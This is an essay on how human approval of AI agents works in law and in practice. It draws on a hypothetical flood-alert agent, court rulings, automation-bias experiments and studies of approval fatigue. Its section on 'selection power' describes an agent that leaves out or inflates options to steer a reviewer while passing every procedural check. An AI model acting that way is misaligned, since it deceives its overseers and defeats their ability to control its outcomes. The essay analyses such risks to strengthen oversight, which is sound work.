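In law, the organisation may remain accountable even for decisions its reviewer approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that services loans and a reviewer who handles three hundred of its proposals a day, including some to freeze customers' accounts. The European Union's AI Act requires the organisation to provide human oversight as a safeguard, and EU data protection law keeps the organisation accountable. On this reading, the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes a parallel moral argument that whoever deploys a system stays answerable for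 it, even if full inspection records give an appearance of control. But data protection law covers only personal data, so it would not settle who answers for a wrong evacuation. Nor would it stop an employer or a newspaper from blaming the reviewer.

The same concern applies to ExxonMobil's oilfield adviser. Zheng and colleagues write that at A2 a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, which keeps accountability "squarely with the human decision-maker". But one of their reasons for choosing A2 is that nobody can independently verify the outputs. The engineer has her own expertise, and the system includes automatic checks on its reasoning. Still, if a recommendation draws on hundreds of reports that she has no time to open, she is accountable for a conclusion she can only partly check.

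### What a named approver needs

A machine's authority should not exceed its ability, and the same principle applies to the person who approves its work. *Meaningful human control* adds that responsibility should not exceed authority, and that final authority is not enough if people lack the ability to use it.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes an approver who lacks the authority to take the actions her role requires from one who has the authority but, because of the automation, has little influence over the outcome. The county can fix the first problem by changing its rules, but the second is harder because her influence depends on what she can see and understand in the time she has.

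*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that accountable officials need discretion as well as a reason to fear punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have the fear without the discretion. Discretion would let the duty officer refuse an alert without asking a superior, remove one zone and approve the rest, or suspend the agent if its forecasts look wrong. If she must wake the director to refuse but not to approve, the county has made approval easier than refusal, and her signature is weaker evidence that she judged the alert to be right.

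Even with those powers, she didn't choose the model, the number of staff on the night shift or the time allowed for a decision. The county therefore also needs to name the official who accepted the remaining risk as the person who answers for those choices. That official needs the power to change them and to withdraw the system.

Sometimes a rule assigns authority that nobody can exercise. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that, because human abilities are limited, the usual principle that a human must have final authority over automation depends on the context. If a pump must shut off within a second to keep water out of an electrical substation, a person named to approve the shutoff could not respond in time but could still be blamed for the result. The county would do better to authorise the machine to shut off the pump by itself and hold the official who authorised it accountable for the result.

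## The line between recommending and acting

ExxonMobil lets its oilfield adviser recommend but not act, and the flood county could set the same rule for its agent. The rule is useful only if people can tell whether the system is recommending or acting. A simple definition is that the system is recommending if a person must decide to follow its output before it has any effect, and acting otherwise.

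The definition works well for the map on the duty officer's desk, which is a recommendation, and for the siren wired to a float in the river, which acts. Other cases are harder because "decision" can mean an hour's thought or a click in the middle of a telephone call, and because a person can't decide on an option she never sees. Three questions help with these cases:

1. What happens if nobody responds?
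2. How often does the outcome differ from the output?
3. Who chose the options that the person sees?

Before anyone uses the system, the county can read its settings to find out what happens when nobody responds. The county needs records from real use or a trial to learn how often outcomes differ from the system's outputs. To find out who chose the options, it needs to look at the work the system did before displaying anything.

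### Four outputs near the line

With the ten-minute veto, the alert goes out even if the duty officer is asleep, so the system is acting rather than recommending. An officer who reads the draft, agrees with it and lets the clock run has made a decision, but the alert didn't depend on it. The county can't know which nights she will read the drafts, so it should classify the arrangement by what happens when she doesn't. Even if she cancelled half of all alerts, the ones she missed would still reach people's phones. She also can't use a veto to add a zone that the system left out.

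A ranked shortlist is harder to classify because it can be both a recommendation and an action. Suppose the county is hiring emergency dispatchers, and software ranks 300 applicants and shows the hiring manager the top ten. For those ten, the list is a recommendation, since nobody gets a job unless the manager acts. But if the manager never opens the other 290 files, the software has in effect rejected those applicants without any person deciding to.

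The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found something similar among real employers. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers with automated recruitment tools thought they were using them for decision support, because managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that the tools were in fact making the decisions. In one case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though a person clicked the button.

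The ICO also describes a recruiter who receives a ranked list, reviews every candidate's score and answers along with other material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. It counts this as real human involvement. The software's output could be the same in both cases, so nobody can classify a shortlist by looking at the software alone.

A risk score is an estimate, not a recommendation, but a rule can make it part of an action. Suppose software gives each household in the valley a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to need help leaving. The score has no effect unless someone uses it. Now suppose the flood committee adopts a rule that every household above 70 gets a bus. If software applies the rule, it dispatches buses based on the score, which makes the score part of an action. If a clerk applies the rule by reading down the list, a person is involved but still doesn't decide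 who gets a bus.

The committee made only part of the decision when it chose 70. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), distinguishes between applying a decision and making a judgement about a person. When a business decides which payment cards to accept, its payment system merely applies that decision. A lettings platform that analyses a person's rental history, payments and behaviour to decide whether they may rent is making a judgement about that person. Under the bus rule, the committee chose the threshold, but the software judged each household when it scored one at 72 and its neighbour at 68.

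A score also makes it harder to tell whether an outcome differs from the system's output, because a score of 68 is consistent with any outcome until someone sets a threshold. Once the county sets the threshold at 70, it can count the households below 70 that got a bus and the households above 70 that didn't.

The last case is a drafted evacuation order that needs the emergency director's signature. The draft is a recommendation because it has no effect until he signs it. But suppose he has signed the last 200 drafts without changing a word. Although each one needed his signature, his review has not yet changed an outcome. The draft also contains only one plan. He could instead evacuate just the two streets nearest the river, or open the school as a shelter, but only if he thinks of it himself and has time to write it.

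The best way to tell whether an output is an action is therefore to ask what happens when nobody responds. This question clearly distinguishes the veto from the unsigned order, and it reveals the action in the shortlist, provided the county asks it about every applicant. The other two questions are about how meaningful a person's decision is when the system does wait for one.

### Control through the choice of options

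*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a paper from the bank Santander's AI lab, uses the term "selection power" for an agent's influence over the options from which somebody else chooses. An agent can exercise this power by shaping which options come up, by showing only some of them, and through the reasons it gives for each. The paper splits autonomy into cognition, selection and action, so an agent that cannot act may still have a great deal of selection power.

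Suppose the county tells its agent to keep evacuations small. The agent considers five plans and shows the officer the three smallest, leaving out the plan that would have moved the people behind the old levee. Each of the three complies with the county's rules and comes with a sensible explanation, and the log is complete. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment", meaning that the system meets every procedural requirement but its outcomes drift from what the organisation wanted. A supervisor who checks each plan on the screen will find nothing wrong, because the problem is the omission of the levee plan.

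The proposed remedy is to take selection away from the agent. A separate component with fixed rules and no goals of its own first draws up a broad list of candidates and freezes it. The agent may score these candidates and write reasons, but it can't add or remove any. Another component removes candidates that break hard rules, keeps those that no other candidate beats on every measure, limits how many come from the same category, and fills the final places partly by lottery. The last component requires an argument for and against each option, then shuffles the options.

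The researchers tested the design on 15 tasks in three banking settings: fraud detection, monitoring of payment systems and quarterly business reviews. The options were AI agents from a small fixed pool, and the scoring agent used several tricks to promote a favoured option. With every protection switched on, 45% of attacks biased what the system displayed without triggering a block. Without the rule that enforces variety, 57% did. Across all configurations, inflating the favoured option's scores worked 83% of the time, while manipulating the display order never worked.

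Another of their measures is the probability that the favourite appears among the displayed options, minus an even share (1/n for n displayed options). With full protection, this measure averaged 0.81, so the probability itself averaged more than 81%. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that their design stops an agent from guaranteeing an outcome but leaves it some influence, which on these figures is a lot.

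The experiment did not test an agent that leaves options out, because under its design the agent no longer draws up the list. The design is sensible, but the experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about omission, the most important danger with a shortlist. The paper also warns that most combinations had few runs and that no people took part, so the percentages are rough and don't show how a real officer would respond.

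Moving selection out of the agent also gives it to whoever writes the fixed rules. If those rules never generate a plan for the people behind the levee, the officer still won't see one. But the committee can read the rules in spring and change them, which it can't do with a choice the agent makes afresh each night. Even with GridOptions, the control-room tool that presents a range of remedies, the range is set before the operator sees it. A panel voting on a shortlist likewise can't see the options that were left off.

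The county could get part of the benefit in a simpler way. It could require the options to always include "evacuate nobody" and "evacuate every zone", let the officer enter her own plan, and have the agent list the plans it rejected. The agent would write that list itself, so the county should not rely on it alone.

### Where the law draws the line

Courts and legislators have had to settle similar questions, mostly about decisions that affect individuals. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This rule might not seem to apply to a company that only produces a score, because another company makes the decision.

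In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument that it merely supplied information and that its clients made the actual decisions. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

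The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected the woman significantly because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore a decision in itself, even though a bank still had to refuse the loan. Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

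One reason for this reading was that the applicant might otherwise have no way to exercise her right to an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score as an automated decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court found that a decision had occurred at the analysis stage of the pipeline, before anybody had chosen what to do. A score's legal status therefore depends partly on how people use it. The same number could be a decision when one bank follows it and only information when another weighs it against everything else it knows, and the company that calculates it may not know how each bank uses it. The Court did not define how much reliance is "strong". The judgment does not directly apply to a forecast of the river, which evaluates no one, but a European county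 that scored its households would have to consider it.

In UK law, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test comes from section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and has been fully in force since February 2026. An organisation may generally make such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

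Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is "meaningful" only if the reviewer assesses the decision while it can still change, has the authority and training to change it, and takes the relevant data into account. The reviewer must do this for every person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have had no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count either. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026. A statutory code is to follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

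The same Act has a different test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Suppose the county's alerts were decisions about individuals, and the officer slept through the ten minutes she had to veto one. She would still have had an opportunity under this test, but her unused veto would hardly be meaningful involvement under the general test.

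The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers only systems intended for a limited job, such as a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task or improving work a person has already completed. Software that tidies the wording of an order the director wrote would fit the last description, but an agent that picks the zones and drafts the order would not.

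A system in the listed areas never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which in EU law means automatically using personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances or reliability. A tool that ranks job applicants in this way remains high-risk however little the manager relies on it. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027, for the listed areas and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

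The US Congress excluded some medical decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exclusion in guidance that it revised in January 2026. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. A program that recommends a drug could satisfy this condition if it shows the patient data and clinical guideline behind the choice, but not if it gives only the drug's name.

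| Test | What it looks at | What is at stake | If a reviewer approves everything unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCHUFA judgment | Influence: how strongly the user draws on the score | Whether the scoring is lawful without an exception | Suggests that the score is already the decision |
| UK Act | Involvement: whether a person meaningfully takes part in each decision | Whether the organisation must provide the safeguards | The decisions are solely automated |
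| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Influence: whether a system with a limited job materially affects the outcome | Whether the high-risk duties apply | Counts against the exemption, which also depends on the intended job |
| FDA guidance | Reviewability: whether a professional can check the basis | Whether the software is a medical device | Does not by itself change the software's status |

The last column shows that no test can replace another. A vendor can satisfy the reviewability condition with a well-designed screen, but a busy doctor may still never open the evidence. Conversely, a conscientious recruiter may spend twenty minutes on each applicant without being able to find out why the software ranked one above another. For a recommendation to remain a recommendation, people need to be able to check its basis, and they need to actually do so.

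### Whether a measured rate can fix the line

A serious objection to any test based on influence is that influence is a matter of degree. If a bank follows a score 95% of the time, the score presumably has a strong influence, but nobody can say why 95% should count and 85% should not. "Strongly", "materially" and "meaningful" all leave the cut-off open, so an organisation can end up on the wrong side without noticing, as the ICO's employers did.

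One reply is that an arbitrary cut-off can still be useful. A speed limit is somewhat arbitrary, but drivers know what it is and the police can measure their speed. An organisation could measure its override rate (the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change) and treat the system's outputs as actions whenever the rate falls below, say, 5%. None of the four legal tests sets such a number, but the county could set one in its own policy.

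The trouble is that a low override rate can also mean good advice. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Very different situations can produce the same rate. The numbers below are invented, and each row gives an override rate of 2%.

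| Situation | Wrong outputs (*e*) | Wrong ones overridden (*d*) | Correct ones overridden (*f*) | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good system, careful reviewer | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Good system, reviewer who overrides at random | 2% | 2% | 2% | About 20 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewer | 20% | 10% | 0% | 180 |

A 5% cut-off would count all three as actions, including the one in which the reviewer catches every error. It would also give that reviewer a reason to reject some correct outputs, because she could not raise her rejection rate any other way. Those rejections would make the decisions worse, although the cut-off is meant to show that a person is making them.

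A high override rate doesn't prove that the person is in control either. The director might change one zone in half of the drafts and accept the agent's other choices every time. A single rate can also hide the cases that matter. In SCHUFA, banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low, but that doesn't show what they did when it was high. The manager in the ICO's case study might override many green marks but hardly any red ones, and the average of the two rates would still look acceptable.

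The ICO had already treated agreement more cautiously in 2019. The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. On this approach, a low override rate is a reason to ask for evidence of genuine assessment, and the decisions are classified based on that evidence.

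Some of that evidence can come from outcomes. The county will eventually learn which zones flooded, so it can estimate how often the agent's drafts were wrong. A lender has less to go on because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the system's, as participants did in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023). If the director has already marked the same zones on his own map, his agreement with the draft isn't mere deference. He may not have time to do this on the night of a flood, but he could do it in exercises or for a sample of drafts.

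How precise a cut-off needs to be also depends on its consequences. Australia will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program is "substantially and directly related" to a decision that significantly affects someone. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that this can include a program that is a key factor in a human decision, and that the duty starts on December 10, 2026. An organisation that draws this line too cautiously adds an unnecessary paragraph to its privacy policy, whereas a credit agency that misjudges the line in SCHUFA may be scoring people unlawfully.

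The county doesn't have to measure the agent's influence to write its own rules on whether the agent may act. It only has to decide whether an alert can go out without a person's consent. The override rate is more useful for deciding when to investigate. If the director has signed 200 drafts unchanged, the county should find out why before it calls him a rubber stamp or the agent excellent. It could assess the agent by comparing the drafts with what the river did, but to assess the director it would need the maps he marked before reading the drafts.

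## When human approval works as a check

An approval gate makes a person respond before anything happens. That does not always lead to better decisions, because a reviewer can miss the system's mistakes and add some of her own. Whether she helps depends on the same three quantities as the override rate: the share of outputs that are wrong (*e*), and the shares of wrong and correct outputs that she overrides (*d* and *f*). After her review,

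final error rate = *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The term with *d* counts the system's errors that she misses, and the term with *f* counts the errors she introduces. The table applies the formula to 1,000 drafts, using invented rates.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | System errors she misses | Errors she adds | Final error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reviewer | 5% | 40% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 4.9% |
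| Sharper reviewer | 5% | 80% | 2% | 10 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Ordinary reviewer, better system | 1% | 40% | 2% | 6 | About 20 | About 2.6% |

The ordinary reviewer stops 20 of the system's 50 errors but adds 19, so she reduces the total by only one. The sharper reviewer reduces it to 29. In the bottom row, the vendor has improved the system so that it would make 10 errors alone, but the ordinary reviewer, working exactly as before, raises the total to about 26.

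Review lowers the error rate only if the system's own error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 4.8% for the ordinary reviewer. An organisation that keeps the same approval step while its system improves may not notice when *e* falls below that point. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) also note in *Beyond Recommendations* that controlled studies often find teams doing worse than the machine or the person would alone.

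The formula gives every error the same weight, but the county wouldn't. Suppose approving a wrong draft does ten times as much harm as overriding a correct one. With the better system, the harm is then 100 units without a reviewer (10 errors at 10 units each) and about 80 with one (6 errors at 10 units each, plus 20 at one unit each). The reviewer is now worth having, even though she raises the number of errors from 10 to about 26.

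The formula also assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it. An officer may recognise that the proposed zones are wrong but replace them with other wrong zones. If the sharper reviewer recognises 80% of wrong drafts but finds the right answer for only half of those, she corrects 40%, and the final error rate rises back to 4.9%.

Finally, the formula covers a single reviewer, leaves out the harm caused by delay, and treats *d* and *f* as fixed. Experiments suggest that both change substantially depending on when the reviewer sees the system's advice, what else she can look at, and how many approvals she has already given.

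### Following advice that is wrong

A reviewer may miss an error because she lacks the information to spot it. But people also follow wrong advice when they have the evidence against it. This tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking is called automation bias.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested for it with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked without help, and the other 42 had one of three versions of an automated aid. The simplest only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated carried out the whole response once the student confirmed.

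All the students had trained on the system and passed a test. The experimenters warned those with an aid that it was not perfectly reliable and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to diagnose. The share who followed the aid was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the aid that also recommended actions, and 36% with the most automated aid. These differences were not statistically significant, but with only 14 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

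Of the 18 students who missed the error, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other 11 had opened every one. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking but not seeing. For the county, a log showing that the duty officer opened the gauge screen is therefore poor evidence that she took in what was on it.

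The same experiment shows why automation bias alone does not justify removing an aid. When the aid was right, students using it got about 100% of their diagnoses right, compared with about 91% for those working alone. Including the fault the aid misdiagnosed, aided students misdiagnosed roughly 2% of faults and unaided students roughly 9%. The aid reduced errors overall but concentrated them on the fault it got wrong, so whether it is worth using depends on how serious the consequences are when it fails.

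### Does more automation make failures worse?

The students' aids differed in their degree of automation, which is higher when a machine handles later stages of a decision or does more within a stage. The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether a higher degree of automation leaves people worse off when the machine fails. It used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

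| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Overall tau with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. In the meta-analysis, following wrong advice counted as a sign of having lost it. Researchers call the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

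Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed a situation with automation that also helped choose what to do. In these, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Not all six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on very few experiments. If that figure is right, much of the risk arises at the third stage of the decision pipeline, before the system carries anything out, so the county would not avoid it by forbidding the agent to send alerts. Once the agent proposes the zones, the officer no longer has to work them out herself, and the meta-analysis suggests that doing this work keeps a person able to take over.

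Manzey and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. A wrong diagnosis misled students about as often when it came alone as when it came with a plan. After the experimenters removed the aids, only the students whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse at controlling the system, and the researchers call the evidence for this weak. In an earlier experiment they describe, wrong information about ice on the aircraft hurt pilots' performance whether or not the aid recommended a response, but it hurt more with a recommendation. A forecast without proposed zones is therefore probably safer than one with them, but it can still mislead the officer if it is wrong.

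In an experiment with an earlier version of the life-support simulation, however, people spent more time checking when the aid acted unless they vetoed it than when it left the actions to them. Those with the veto also coped better when the aid broke down. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto came with a fixed time for checking and that practice may have affected the results. The county would be rash to adopt its ten-minute veto on this evidence.

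*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) gives the full results of Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment with nuclear plant crews, the strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect. The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control room simulator. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, as Jamieson and Skraaning had already reported, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

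Three of the four researchers who wrote the meta-analysis replied with a colleague in 2020. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the automation under study did not fail. It was a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant broke. A more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so the result doesn't show how crews cope when the aid itself is wrong.

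They also object to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed real differences. But the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop.

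The objection about the valve matters most to the county. The nuclear experiment resembles a night when a levee breaks while the agent's forecasts remain sound, and more automation might help then, whereas an approval gate is meant to protect against a wrong draft. But the reply offers no new evidence that the effect occurs among experts, and Wickens and colleagues themselves regard that question as open. More direct evidence comes from experiments that gave experts bad advice and recorded what they did.

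### Pilots and trauma doctors

Zhang and colleagues asked 32 professional pilots to handle three emergencies in a flight simulator. In one, the destination airport closed and the pilots had to choose another. Eight pilots had a display with no AI, and eight had a system that recommended airports once the emergency began. Another eight had a system that highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but made no recommendations. The last eight had both the highlights and the recommendations.

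The system's top recommendation, Hanover, was a trap. It was one of the airports the airline preferred, but heavy traffic made it a bad choice, and the system did not take traffic into account. The experimenters had told the pilots that the system considered only what the table on the screen showed.

| Display | Pilots who chose Hanover |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
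| Highlights throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover as pilots with no AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The figures for the other two displays are weaker still and don't show that highlights are safer than recommendations.

The pilots' spoken reasoning helps explain the error. In the group with recommendations only, two pilots thought about the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves. The highlights could also mislead pilots, because they marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, which was a better choice. Several pilots considered the wet runways harmless but still found the red hard to ignore. The county's agent could steer an officer in the same way by colouring its map, without recommending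 anything.

The systems did have benefits. When an engine failed, pilots with the highlights decided 99 seconds faster on average than pilots with no AI.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern among trauma doctors. Thirty-five medical providers from six US health systems, nearly all physicians, each watched 12 simulated cases of injured children. Under time pressure, they decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. Some cases had no AI support, some had a display that gathered the important findings, and the rest had that display plus recommendations, a quarter of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers excluded one participant because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

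The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the display and recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The display alone produced no significant improvement, but it did not differ significantly from the display with recommendations either, so the experiment does not show how much the recommendations added.

The timing raises more doubt about that. The recommendations appeared only after the spoken report on the patient ended, and the two displays were identical until then. Yet when providers chose their final answer during the report, they were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with the display alone. Some of this gap may exist because providers who changed a wrong answer after seeing the recommendations no longer count among those who answered during the report. Chance or differences between cases could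 explain the rest.

Wrong recommendations seem to have misled few providers. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the provider was still working on the case. The final answer was also wrong in 34 of these, but in 26 of the 34 the provider had chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. So the wrong advice could have caused at most eight errors.

The larger problem was that providers ignored good advice. Correct recommendations appeared in 203 decisions while the provider was still working, and in 69 of these the final answer was wrong. Using these counts in the review formula gives a *d* of about 51% and an *f* of about 34%. If a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, the final error rate is about 38%, compared with 25% if the providers had accepted every recommendation. They could not have known that accepting everything would produce fewer errors, since nobody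 told them how accurate the system was. The researchers had also picked borderline cases. Still, a reviewer who resists wrong recommendations can be a poor check if she resists correct ones just as strongly.

The difference in timing may explain why the pilots and the doctors behaved differently. The pilots saw the recommendations as they began to weigh their options, while most of the doctors had already answered. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice is a known way to reduce overreliance, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that it can make people less likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong. In the formula, it raises both *d* and *f*. Suppose it raised *d* from 40% to 60% and *f* from 2% to 4%. The final error rate would fall from 13.6% to 11.2% for a system that is wrong 20% of the time, but rise from 4.9% to 5.8% for one that is wrong 5% of the time.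 The county should therefore find out roughly how often its agent is wrong before it makes officers mark their own maps first.

### Approving the same thing many times

The pilots made three decisions and the doctors a few dozen, but someone who approves an AI agent's actions may face hundreds of requests a day. Most of the evidence on the effects of this repetition comes from software development, where agents write code and run commands on a programmer's computer.

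Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The company later measured how well such approvals work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers did a coding task with the agent, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

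If 50 of every 1,000 requests were dangerous, testers at the start of a session would stop eight or nine of them, and testers who had already answered 50 requests would stop two or three.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary programmers would. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with its own automated check. But the basic design is good because the experimenters knew that the command was dangerous, so harmless requests can't explain the low refusal rate.

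In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that people examine plans more carefully. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the job, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect bad plans. It does show that the same people will object when the question seems worth answering. The county could ask its officer to approve one evacuation plan instead of forty separate messages, provided that the messages can't then depart from the plan.

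Professional code reviewers show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive. In the study's interpretation, the changes spent more time in a queue and reviewers spent less time inspecting them.

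Some innocent explanations for the rise in approvals don't fit the evidence. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller, and the rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which counts against the idea that the agents were improving. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell. But experienced reviewers may have learned to give agents the jobs that agents do well, in which case more of the code would deserve approval. The approval and comment rates aren't enough to settle this, because *d* depends on which approved changes were faulty.

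Some people stop reviewing individual actions. According to The Decoder, a February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Since manual approval was the default, part of the change may just be users switching to the setting they prefer.

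That change may be sensible for a programmer who can undo most of what the agent does. It is more worrying in an organisation that approved a system on the understanding that a person would consent to each action. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands of a certain kind, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If the county's software has a "don't ask again" button, a tired officer can raise the agent's autonomy above the level the county authorised. For evacuation alerts, the county should have the vendor remove that button.

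### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. This requirement will apply once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues, who wrote the paper, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

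According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight requires an overseer who has the relevant information, notices it, interprets it correctly and is able to intervene. It also requires an intervention that would work in the situation. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what. This is evidence that people can use the framework, but not that it prevents harm. Together with the experiments, the framework suggests that a reviewer needs time, independent information, skill and the power to refuse.

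The time she needs depends on what she has to check. If a careful check of one zone takes the duty officer four minutes and the agent proposes twelve zones, she needs 48 minutes. In a ten-minute window, she can check two zones and has to guess about the rest. Those of Manzey's students who caught the wrong diagnosis had slowed down when a reading didn't fit, though time alone did not make students catch it. An officer with a backlog of requests has little chance to slow down. Easier checks also help. The students completed 98% of the necessary steps when a check involved two readings, and 91% when they also had to test the system by intervening in it. If the county put the two or three most informative gauge readings next to each proposed zone, more officers would probably look at them.

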